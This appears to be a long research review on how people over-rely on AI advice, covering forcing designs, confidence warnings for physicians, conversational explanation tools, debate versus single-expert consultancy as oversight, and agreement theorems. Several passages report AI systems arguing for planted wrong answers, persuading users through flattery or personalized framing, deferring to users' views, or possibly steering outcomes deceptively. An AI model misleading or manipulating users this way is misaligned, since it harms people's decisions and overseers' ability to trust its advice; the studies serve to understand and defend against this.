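Counterarguments have to be more persuasive when the AI's advice is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its counterarguments lead users to reject 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. In every 100 cases, users reject eight right answers and avoid at most two wrong ones. To break even, the counterarguments would have to be at least four times as likely to make users reject wrong advice as right advice. That is hard to guarantee, because a language model that can write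 a fluent case for any answer can probably write one against it too.

The most relevant experiments don't suggest that opposing evidence is enough by itself. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw a recommendation with evidence on both sides did no better than those who saw only the recommendation, and they took 16 seconds longer per decision. In the house-price experiment, the group that saw the AI's prediction also saw any evidence against it, yet still gave the AI's wrong answer 73.9% of the time. But both displays listed factors for and against, and a reasoned objection in words might have more effect.

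*It makes you think* (2025) tested short critiques of an AI's suggestions, called "provocations", and reported that they helped restore critical thinking in office work. This is encouraging, but it could lead people to reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Some of the apparent support for this approach comes from a misreading of Buçinca and colleagues. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* credits them with showing that over-reliance falls when users must consider why the AI might be wrong, but their participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, waited for it or clicked to see it, and nobody asked them to argue against it.

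### Time and annoyance

A compulsory 30-second wait would add half an hour to the day of a loan officer who handles 60 applications. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the officer would spend 24 of those minutes on applications where its advice was right. Other designs take less time, and the house-price experiment shows that evidence on several options doesn't always slow people down.

Users may also dislike being made to think. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. They rated their wish to use the system at 3.44 with forcing and 3.75 without it, although they benefited from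 forcing at least as much as anyone. People low in the trait showed no such preference.

When the AI was wrong, people in the meal experiment tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so satisfaction surveys are a poor guide to which design to buy. But a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to give up on systems that demand effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. The researcher expects doctors and judges to tolerate some friction. Doctors have limits too. *Who Does What?* notes the risk of "alert fatigue", in which people start to ignore warnings because they get too many, and cites work suggesting that forcing can sometimes make automation bias worse.

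Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would reduce delay and annoyance and avoid interfering with most correct advice, but the system would need some way to recognize the doubtful cases.

### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The same team had earlier shown that planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. In the new trial, 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations and randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations alone or with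 a two-part warning.

The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes the warning. Physicians who opened a recommendation first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) also rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of a signal beside it. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, an average of 85% would produce a red signal and 95% an orange one.

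As in the earlier trial, graders didn't know which group each physician was in. According to Syfrah, a site that reproduces the registration, the most accurate main diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable one earned 9, and every other correct item, such as a piece of evidence, earned at most 1. The main diagnosis therefore counted for much of the score.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is good evidence that the warnings helped overall when half of the recommendations contained errors. The researchers' summary reports only this average difference, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected performance on cases with flawed recommendations and cases with correct ones separately. That split is important because the study's registered main aim was to improve performance on the flawed cases.

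If the average weights all six cases equally and the warnings changed nothing on the three sound recommendations, they raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. If the warnings also made physicians doubt sound advice and lowered scores there by 3 points, the gain on flawed advice would have to be about 18 points. The warnings would then improve average scores only if more than about one recommendation in seven was flawed, so they could lower average scores at a hospital whose AI made fewer mistakes.

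The trial also can't show whether the physicians thought harder. A red signal is new information, in effect a second opinion from three other AI assessments, so a physician could score higher by simply following it. This would still help patients if the signal were reliable, but the user would be trusting the colour instead of the recommendation. The trial didn't separate the effect of the colour from that of the reminder about general accuracy, which takes far fewer resources to provide.

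The planted errors may have made the signal look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that people had altered to make them wrong, so it may have detected mistakes that it would not have made itself. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might make some of the same ones. A doctor who sees a green signal beside a shared mistake may be more likely to accept it than one who sees no signal.

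## Letting users question the AI

A designer who chooses an explanation in advance has to guess what the user will want to know. The AI may cite the cloudy lung and the white cell count while the doctor is wondering about the cough that the patient's whole family has. A doctor who can ask questions can find out whether the AI took the cough into account.

The doctor could also use questions to test the advice, such as whether the AI would still answer "pneumonia" if the white cell count were normal. The doctor could look for contradictions by asking which findings support bronchitis and later which count against it. If the same finding appears on both lists, at least one of the AI's answers is wrong.

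### From a typed question to an answer

TalkToModel, an early system for asking such questions, works with prediction models that use tables of data, such as patients' ages and test results. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A language model first translates the user's question into commands. For example, a user might ask what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. The commands select those patients, raise the index and run the prediction model again. TalkToModel then puts the results into a prewritten sentence. In this example, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

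The language model turns the user's question into commands and never writes the answer itself, so it can't invent a figure, but it can misread the question. On test questions about the diabetes data, the best version produced exactly the right commands 76.8% of the time.

If the user asks which factors mattered most, the system has to choose an explanation method, and methods such as LIME and SHAP can disagree. To favour faithful explanations, TalkToModel computes several sets of factor weights, randomly alters the factors that each set ranks highest, and shows the set whose top factors change the prediction most.

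Slack and colleagues compared the system with a conventional dashboard of menus and charts. Forty-five health workers answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. They got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting questions they gave up on as wrong. The study shows that conversation makes facts about a model easier to find. It did not test whether those facts improve decisions, because the participants never had to decide whether a patient had diabetes.

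### Loan decisions with an assistant to question

He and colleagues tested this with 306 people. Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. A second could also look up five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and a third got the same explanations by clicking on questions in a chat window. A fourth used a version of the chat that referred back to the three factors each person had named as most important to their first answer. The fifth could type any question to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and described the results.

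| Group | Accuracy | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | Right first answers kept after wrong advice (RSR) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the user's own factors | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

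Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and all of them were less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 70%. But when the advice was wrong, people in all four groups given explanations were much less likely to keep a right answer than people given advice alone, and each of these drops was significant. The evidence that explanations helped people accept corrections is weaker, since only the chat with set questions had a significantly higher RAIR than advice alone.

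People with the language-model assistant accepted about as many corrections as people with the dashboard, but they kept right answers less than half as often. They also spent almost twice as long on the study. They took 40 minutes longer on ten applications than the group that saw only advice, and were no more accurate.

The 11% figure is less certain than the others. He and colleagues added the assistant in a follow-up that was not part of their registered plan, so the people who used it may have differed from the rest. Each participant also saw only three pieces of wrong advice. Incentives may have played a part too. Participants received £4 for a study the researchers expected to take half an hour, plus five pence per correct decision, so anyone still working after an hour had little reason to argue with the assistant.

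The 61 people who used the assistant typed 1,946 messages, or about three per application. Around 40% were questions the researchers had suggested. Others were greetings or requests for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. Answers to such requests would mostly repeat the advice.

But people did test the AI by editing applicants' details to see how the prediction would change, and by asking for the smallest change that would flip it. They did this more often than people with either version of the chat. These tests show how the AI responds to different applicants, but not whether this one will repay. It might have been more useful to ask which kinds of applicant the AI tends to get wrong. TalkToModel can answer that sort of question, but it was not one of the five sorts that He and colleagues' tools could handle.

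### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' term for believing you understand how something works in more detail than you do. Many people are confident that they know how a zip works until they have to describe it step by step. Similarly, a user who has asked an AI several questions and received fluent answers may wrongly feel able to judge its advice.

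The experiment did not test this idea directly. People who felt they understood the important factors were less likely to keep right answers (a correlation of −0.29) and were no more accurate overall. An illusion of understanding could explain this, but so could a general trust in machines, because participants with a trusting disposition reported more understanding and also kept fewer right answers.

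Other results fit the idea less well. Reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two versions of the chat. He and colleagues also measured actual understanding by comparing the three factors each person named with the factors that weighed most in the AI's prediction. People who did well on this measure also kept fewer right answers, even though their understanding was real by this test. People with the language-model assistant did worst on it, but that would show an illusion only if they also felt they understood the AI well.

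A better test would ask people to rate their understanding, predict the AI's answers for new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell, the first ones were probably too high. Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines came closer to this because it measured both how well people thought they understood the AI and how well they could predict it.

Another, simpler explanation for the loan results is that every tool explained why the AI had given its answer, so each question gave the user another reason to accept it.

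### How people behave when they over-rely

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in what people do on screen. They asked 77 people to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. A chatbot based on GPT-4 helped them, but the researchers had planted errors in its answers and instructed it to defend them. They measured over-reliance mainly by how many of these errors ended up in people's work. Software recorded every click, scroll and keystroke and grouped similar stretches of activity.

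People who copied more of the errors tended to paste whole paragraphs into their work, five or six times a minute, and change little afterwards. Those who copied fewer pasted less, edited particular words and often read the task carefully before consulting the chatbot. In the ranking task, the people who relied on the chatbot most went back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and made their own list.

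Designs that depend on users' questions carry a risk, because users who suspect an error may raise it with the same AI that made it and then accept its answer. In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, as if in doubt, then typed a challenge or a follow-up question. One of them wrote, "But there is no air on the moon?" These people were still among those who relied on the chatbot most. One explained that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me".

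Another participant, who relied on the chatbot less, asked it about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used, then ranked the items alone. Asking an AI for facts may be safer than asking it to defend its answer, but one person's account is weak evidence, and the AI can get facts wrong too.

These patterns are correlations. The tasks had a 15-minute limit, and some people may have pasted more because they were short of time. Liu and colleagues also gave every stretch of activity the score for the whole task, so they can't tell whether a particular action led to a particular mistake. They suggest that software could respond to the patterns, for instance by highlighting names and numbers to check when a user pastes a long passage, but they have not tested this.

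Many people also ask very little. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants could question an adviser for up to five minutes about each answer, but the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes and contained about six messages, including the adviser's. The final conversations were about questions that people had felt unsure of. In these, the adviser persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that talking to the adviser helped people tell true arguments from false ones. Across all four experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting it.

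A conversation can also give an AI information about the user that makes its arguments more persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preset ranking, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's background and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it used the same evidence without this framing. People noticed that the AI with this framing had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as significantly more correct or trustworthy. All the possible rankings were defensible, so the changes showed influence rather than over-reliance.

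### One adviser or two opponents

Users who know far less than the AI find it hardest to ask good questions. Suppose a chatbot quotes clause 8 of a tenant's contract and says the landlord may keep the deposit, but clause 14 contains an exception that covers the tenant. If the tenant has not read the contract, they can ask whether the chatbot is sure, but they have no reason to ask about clause 14.

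Researchers study this problem in a setup called consultancy. An expert defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and a judge who knows less questions the expert before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. The alternative is debate, in which two experts defend opposite answers in front of the judge. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

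In two early experiments, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The experts had the text and could show the judges short passages, which software marked as genuine quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used either people, many from a university debating team, or GPT-4 as the experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the later GPT-4-Turbo and selected its most persuasive arguments.

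Later experiments moved to questions about the real world, on which people already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In all four studies the judge chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

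| Study | Experts | Judges' accuracy with one expert | Judges' accuracy with two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did better in four of the five comparisons, by about ten points each time. The exception is probably due to GPT-4 being bad at deceiving judges. Judges who questioned it alone were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants were much better at deception, fooling judges 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer.

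Michael and colleagues read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In about half of those with a single human expert, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an expert who was defending the wrong answer. The tenant has the same problem with clause 14. An opponent who has read the contract has a reason to quote the clause, so the tenant doesn't need to think of asking about it.

The judges' own questions seem to have added little. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they could question both sides of a debate or only read the transcript. The researchers had expected questions to help, because judges could use them to steer the debate towards whatever was unclear. They also found that, with AI judges, more persuasive experts lowered accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate. If people respond the same way, questioning a single AI will become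 riskier as models get better at arguing.

In the COVID-19 experiment, people often gave up right answers when a single AI adviser argued against them, even though they could question it throughout. They kept a right first answer 49.3% of the time when the AI argued against it (RSR), and corrected a wrong one 74.7% of the time when the AI argued against that (RAIR). People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics' final accuracy was also 4.7 points higher after debates, but this difference could be due to chance.

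The newest result is more modest than the paper's title suggests. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' accuracy improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), while the accuracy of those who heard one expert went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above chance.

Consultancy is also a harsh test of a single adviser, because the consultant is wrong half the time and few real systems are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a related point and does not force its single adviser to defend falsehoods. In Michael and colleagues' results, judges were right in 60% of the cases in which a human consultant defended the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one. By a rough calculation from those rates, judges would be at least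 as accurate with a consultant as with a debate if the consultant were right more than about 86% of the time. Judges would probably question a reliable consultant less, though, and miss more of its errors. Even so, the case for adding an opponent is strongest when an AI is often wrong or may have a reason to mislead.

### When an opponent does not help

An opposing AI can only point out problems it detects. If both AIs overlook clause 14, or learned the same mistake from the same data, neither will alert the tenant. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the expert defending the right answer had failed to use important evidence. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right.

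The judge also has to pay attention. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the side that was right. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either expert could answer the other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate between very capable systems may become too long or too subtle for a person to follow.

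Debates need evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, an expert defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supports it. A contract can supply such quotations, but a loan application has no passage that would settle whether the applicant will repay.

An opponent can also cast doubt on a correct answer. When Carro and colleagues had AI models judge the debates as well, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debates to 78.9% afterwards, though this could be chance (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, so a well-informed judge can become more or less accurate.

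Finally, all of these experiments gave the judge two answers, one of which was correct, but a doctor can't be sure that either AI is arguing for the right diagnosis. If one AI argues for pneumonia and the other for bronchitis, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung, each may expose the flaws in the other's case without mentioning the clot.

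## What an exchange of judgements can achieve in theory

In a debate between two AIs, the user only has to judge. But a doctor who has examined the patient also has evidence to contribute, so the doctor and an AI could each give an estimate, hear the other's and revise their own. Economists and computer scientists have proved how much such an exchange can achieve, under assumptions that real users may not meet.

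### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same probabilities before seeing any evidence and revise them exactly as probability theory requires. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

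The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it were common knowledge that a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 70% and an AI puts it at 40%. The doctor would say 70% in every situation that this common knowledge leaves open, so pneumonia must be present in 70% of those situations. The AI would say 40% in every one of them, so pneumonia must also be present in 40% of them, which is impossible.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias nobody knows. One person has seen it land heads once and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other has seen it land tails once and says 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. They reach this figure by combining their evidence rather than averaging their estimates. If both had seen heads, both would have said 2/3, and after the exchange both should move up to 3/4.

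Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives a case in which one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, but one of them is unsure whether the other knows theirs. Announcing the figures removes this doubt, provided the two trust each other.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them, provided there are finitely many things each might have seen. But for any number of steps, there is a possible conversation in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step, when they agree.

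People can convey information even by repeating the same estimate. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two people each say 25% twice, and then both jump to 75%. Each repetition after the first shows that the speaker has not seen evidence that would have made them certain, and this gradually rules out possibilities. The paper also proves that two perfectly rational people could produce almost any finite sequence of estimates, as long as neither contradicts a claim of complete certainty. A hospital therefore can't tell from one record of estimates whether a doctor who moved to the AI's answer had weighed it or just given in.

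### When an estimate reveals the evidence

Suppose the outcome is A + B, where A and B are independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The user sees A and the AI sees B. The user expects B to be 0, so the user's estimate is A. This tells the AI what A is, and it replies A + B. If A is 2 and B is −1, the user says 2 and the AI replies 1, which is correct. The expected squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and outcome) falls from 1 to 0:

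user's estimate: average of (A + B − A)² = average of B² = 1

AI's reply: average of (A + B − (A + B))² = 0

Naive averaging of the two first estimates would give (A + B)/2 and leave an error of 0.5.

Now suppose that A and B are fair coin tosses, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The user sees one coin and the AI sees the other, so each estimates the probability of a 1 as one half. They agree at once and learn nothing from the exchange, so the squared error stays at 0.25, even though the two tosses together determine the outcome.

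Something similar could happen in recruitment. Suppose a candidate will work only in Leeds or only in York, and a vacancy is in one of those cities. The recruiter knows which city the candidate wants, and the AI has the vacancy's location. If both cities are equally likely, each estimates a 50% chance of a match, and exchanging these estimates gives neither any new information. If the recruiter says "She only wants Leeds", the AI can determine whether the vacancy matches.

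Sharing reasons can therefore convey information that sharing verdicts can lose. An estimate reduces everything a person knows to one number, and different evidence can produce the same number. In the first example, each value of A leads to a different estimate, so nothing is lost. In the second, heads and tails both lead to an estimate of one half, so the estimate does not reveal how the coin landed. Reasons only help if they are true, and an AI that misstates where the vacancy is would spoil the recruiter's decision.

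Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call cases like the two coins rare, because for almost any choice of probabilities the first exchange reveals everything. A forum post reviewing *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains this with slightly unfair dice, and the same reasoning applies to coins. If the AI's coin lands heads 51% of the time, a user who sees heads puts the chance of a difference at 49%, and one who sees tails puts it at 51%. The AI can then tell which side the user saw, but only if the user gives the exact figure rather than rounding to 50%. Real estimates are usually round, so cases like the two coins may be more common in practice than in theory.

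### A procedure for users and AI

Real doctors and AIs don't start with identical beliefs, and neither can do the calculations that the theorem assumes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a weaker one that can be checked against outcomes. It considers a doctor who knows things the AI doesn't, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

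For each case, the AI states an estimate, the doctor replies with another, the AI revises its estimate, and so on. They stop when two successive estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance, ε. Both then learn the outcome and move on to the next case.

The condition concerns calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 70% of the cases to which the forecaster gives 70%. Conversation calibration also requires this within each group of cases where the other side has just said the same thing, and in every round of the conversation. For a doctor replying v to an AI that has just said v′, it means that

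sum of (v − outcome) over all cases with that pair of estimates = 0

where the outcome is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise. If the AI says 40% and the doctor replies 70%, then 70% of such patients must turn out to have pneumonia. The AI has to meet the same condition when it replies to the doctor. An ideal reasoner would take account of the whole conversation, but this condition looks only at the last two estimates. Collina and colleagues allow small errors and group similar estimates together, since exact figures would rarely recur.

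This is enough to make disagreement productive. Among the patients in the example, the AI's 40% has an average squared error of 0.30 and the doctor's 70% has one of 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the last estimate by at least ε lowers the squared error on those cases by at least ε². If at least a share δ of all conversations is still going after a round, that round lowers the average error over all cases by at least ε²δ. The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so with enough cases, all but a share δ of conversations end within

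1/(ε²δ) rounds

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and δ at 10%, the bound is 1,000 rounds. Scott Aaronson had earlier proved a bound of the same form for ideal reasoners. The 1,000 rounds are a worst case, and a good AI leaves less to correct. If its first estimates have an average error of 0.1, the same argument gives at most about 100 rounds, which is still far more than a doctor would go through. The number of cases needed is a bigger obstacle. When both sides use the calibration method that Collina and colleagues propose, the proof may need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, or a billion with the same tolerance and δ.

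On average, the final estimates are guaranteed to have no more squared error than either the AI's first estimate or the user's first reply, apart from a term that shrinks as cases accumulate. Longer conversations bring larger guaranteed gains. But the user first replies after seeing the AI's first estimate, so the guarantee does not compare the final estimates with what the user would have said alone. It is therefore weaker than complementarity, because seeing the AI's estimates can make a real user less accurate on average, though it can't do this to an ideal reasoner.

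Collina and colleagues let any existing model take part in the exchange by adding a routine that records how often the event happened for each round and each range of user estimates. If only 60% of patients have pneumonia when the doctor's first reply is about 70%, the AI learns to answer with about 60%. In this basic version, the AI bases its later replies entirely on that record and no longer uses the X-ray.

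Doctors may prefer to discuss treatments instead of percentages. In a second version of the procedure, both sides name the action they think best, and they agree when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as their own. The bound is then about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 at the same settings, although the tolerance now applies to the value of the action.

### When agreement pools the evidence

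The two-coin example meets the calibration condition perfectly, because both sides say 50% and the coins do differ half the time. Conversation calibration therefore can't guarantee that people who agree have used everything they know between them.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, worked out when agreement does achieve this. They first require more than calibration from each side. Take all the cases in which the AI said 40% and the doctor replied 70%. Calibration means that no other single number would have been a better reply to all of them. The new condition is that no rule from a chosen set, applied to what the doctor saw in each case, would have given better replies either. Suppose the doctor says 70% for all these patients, but those with a painful abdomen mostly turn out to be healthy. The doctor could still be calibrated, but would fail the new condition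 if the set includes a rule that uses this sign.

They then impose a "weak learning" condition on the rules themselves. If a rule that uses both sides' evidence predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only one side's evidence must also predict at least slightly better than a constant guess. This must hold for every possible group of cases, including those where the two sides already agree on an estimate. So if their combined evidence could still improve that estimate, one side can find part of the improvement from its own evidence and report it.

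When both conditions hold, the final estimates become, over many cases, as accurate as the best rule in the chosen set that uses all the evidence, and neither side has to show the other what it saw. The weak learning condition holds for weighted sums, such as A + B, as long as the weights are bounded. It fails for the two coins, since neither coin alone improves on a guess of one half. Collina and colleagues also prove that their approach needs this condition. Whenever it fails, there are cases in which both sides can keep announcing the overall average and neither can do better alone, although a joint rule would.

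Earlier work needed a stricter condition, called information substitutes, under which each side's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. A nurse and an AI might easily violate it. Suppose the AI reads a patient's weight from a faulty scale, and the nurse knows only how far off the scale is. Let Y be the true weight and N the scale's error, each measured from its average. They are independent, and each has variance 1. The AI sees Y + N, and its best estimate of Y is half of that, with an error of 0.5. N alone gives the nurse no information about Y, so the nurse's best estimate is 0, with an error of 1.

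No combination of these two first estimates improves on the AI's alone, because the nurse's is always 0. But in a conversation, the nurse hears the AI's estimate, doubles it to recover Y + N, subtracts N and gets exactly Y. Collina and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that interaction can be necessary even when every best rule is a simple weighted sum. The example also shows why a single round of averaging is a poor test of what a user and an AI could achieve together.

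The guaranteed progress is slow. For ideal reasoners and weighted sums, the bound on the remaining gap to the best joint rule shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The examples above finish in two or three rounds, and the bound may greatly overstate the gap in ordinary cases.

Later papers study forms of advice other than a single estimate. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies shortlists of possible answers, which suit a doctor choosing among diagnoses, and notes that it is hard to turn agreed estimates into shortlists with guaranteed benefits. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) lets users set rules for the collaboration and proves that its method enforces them over a series of conversations. The method works by controlling the AI's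 shortlists, so the guarantee does not cover other ways of expressing uncertainty.

### If users are not calibrated

Aumann noted that people who respect each other often still disagree about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. The calculation is also hard, because a user who hears "85%" has to work out what evidence might have led the AI to that figure. Many people would probably just move towards a figure between the AI's and their own.

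Some miscalibration in the user does little harm because a calibrated AI can correct it. If a doctor says 90% whenever the true rate is 70%, the AI learns to reply 70%, which lowers the squared error by 0.04. When only the AI is calibrated, each of its replies is still on average at least as accurate as the user's last estimate, apart from the usual small error term. The AI can correct naive averaging in the same way. In the A + B example, a user who hears B and answers (A + B)/2 always gives half the right value, so the AI can learn to double it.

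If the user is uncalibrated, the limit on the number of rounds no longer holds, because the user can raise the error again at every turn. The result may also be worse than the AI's first estimate. Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia, and the AI's first estimates, each either 90% or 10%, are calibrated and have an error of 0.09. A careless doctor replies 30% or 70% at random, with an error of 0.29. In the AI's records, half the patients have pneumonia whichever figure the doctor gives, so in the basic version of the procedure the AI's next estimate is 50%, with an error of 0.25. This is better than the doctor's reply but worse than the AI's first estimate, because the procedure discards the information in that first estimate.

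The stricter condition from 2025 prevents this, because it requires the AI's later estimates to be at least as good as those of any rule in its set that uses the AI's own evidence. But the user still makes the final decision, so no condition on the AI can protect a patient whose doctor ignores its last estimate.

### If users defer

A user who repeats the AI's estimate can pass the test of conversation calibration, because the repeated estimate is calibrated if the AI's is. The two agree at once, and the result is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. The guarantees of quick agreement and of doing no worse than the AI's first estimate therefore still hold, even though the user contributes nothing. In the A + B example, the AI estimates B, the user repeats it, and the error stays at 1. The AI can't correct this error, as it could with averaging, because the user's reply contains no information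 about A.

The 2025 condition rules out such deference, since a user who saw A could have done better by adding it. It would be the more useful standard for a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors contribute anything. However, checking it requires a record of what the doctors saw as well as what they said.

### If the AI yields

An AI might also repeat the user's view instead of keeping its own. How much harm this does depends on who speaks first. If the AI starts with B, a good user replies A + B, and the AI does no harm by repeating that. If the user starts with A and the AI repeats it, the user never learns B and the error stays at 1. In the procedure in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, the AI speaks first, and as long as the user is calibrated, the result is still at least as accurate as the AI's first estimate. Designers who want users to answer first could have the AI record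 its estimate before it sees the user's answer.

An ideal reasoner who knows how the AI works stays calibrated however it behaves, and would not count it as evidence when the AI merely repeats the user's judgement. A user who doesn't know how the AI works may mistake that repetition for confirmation. Suppose pneumonia had a 50% chance before anyone saw evidence, and the doctor's own examination raises it to 70%. If the doctor believes that the AI also reached 70% from equally strong, independent evidence, the doctor should move to about 84%. If the AI only repeated the doctor's estimate, the right figure is still 70%. If the user was badly calibrated to begin with, agreement with an AI that defers to them guarantees nothing about accuracy.

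Collina and colleagues assume that both sides take part honestly, and warn that a capable AI might deceptively steer the outcome. They leave it to future work to protect against such deception and to test the procedure in practice.

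## Combining the user's reasoning with the AI's

A doctor and an AI that disagree about a patient may still agree on most of the evidence. Both may treat a high white cell count as evidence of pneumonia and differ only over how much a week-long cough counts against it. Ordinary decision support gives the doctor one answer to accept or reject as a whole. In deliberation, the user and the AI both state their reasons, discuss their differences and may revise their views. In theory, this can bring out information that they would miss by exchanging only estimates.

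### Discussing one factor at a time

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system for such discussions and tried it on admissions to an American graduate school. The user sees an applicant's profile, including grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters, and predicts whether the applicant will get in.

The user first sets a slider for each factor to show how many percentage points it adds to or takes from the applicant's chances. These ratings add up to an overall estimate. Once the user submits them, the AI's ratings appear beside them. If the user rates the applicant's grades −5 and the AI rates them +13, the AI points out the conflict and asks the user to defend or question the figures. After each round of discussion, the user can change a rating, keep it, continue the discussion or turn to another factor. The AI may change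 its rating too, and the user makes the final decision.

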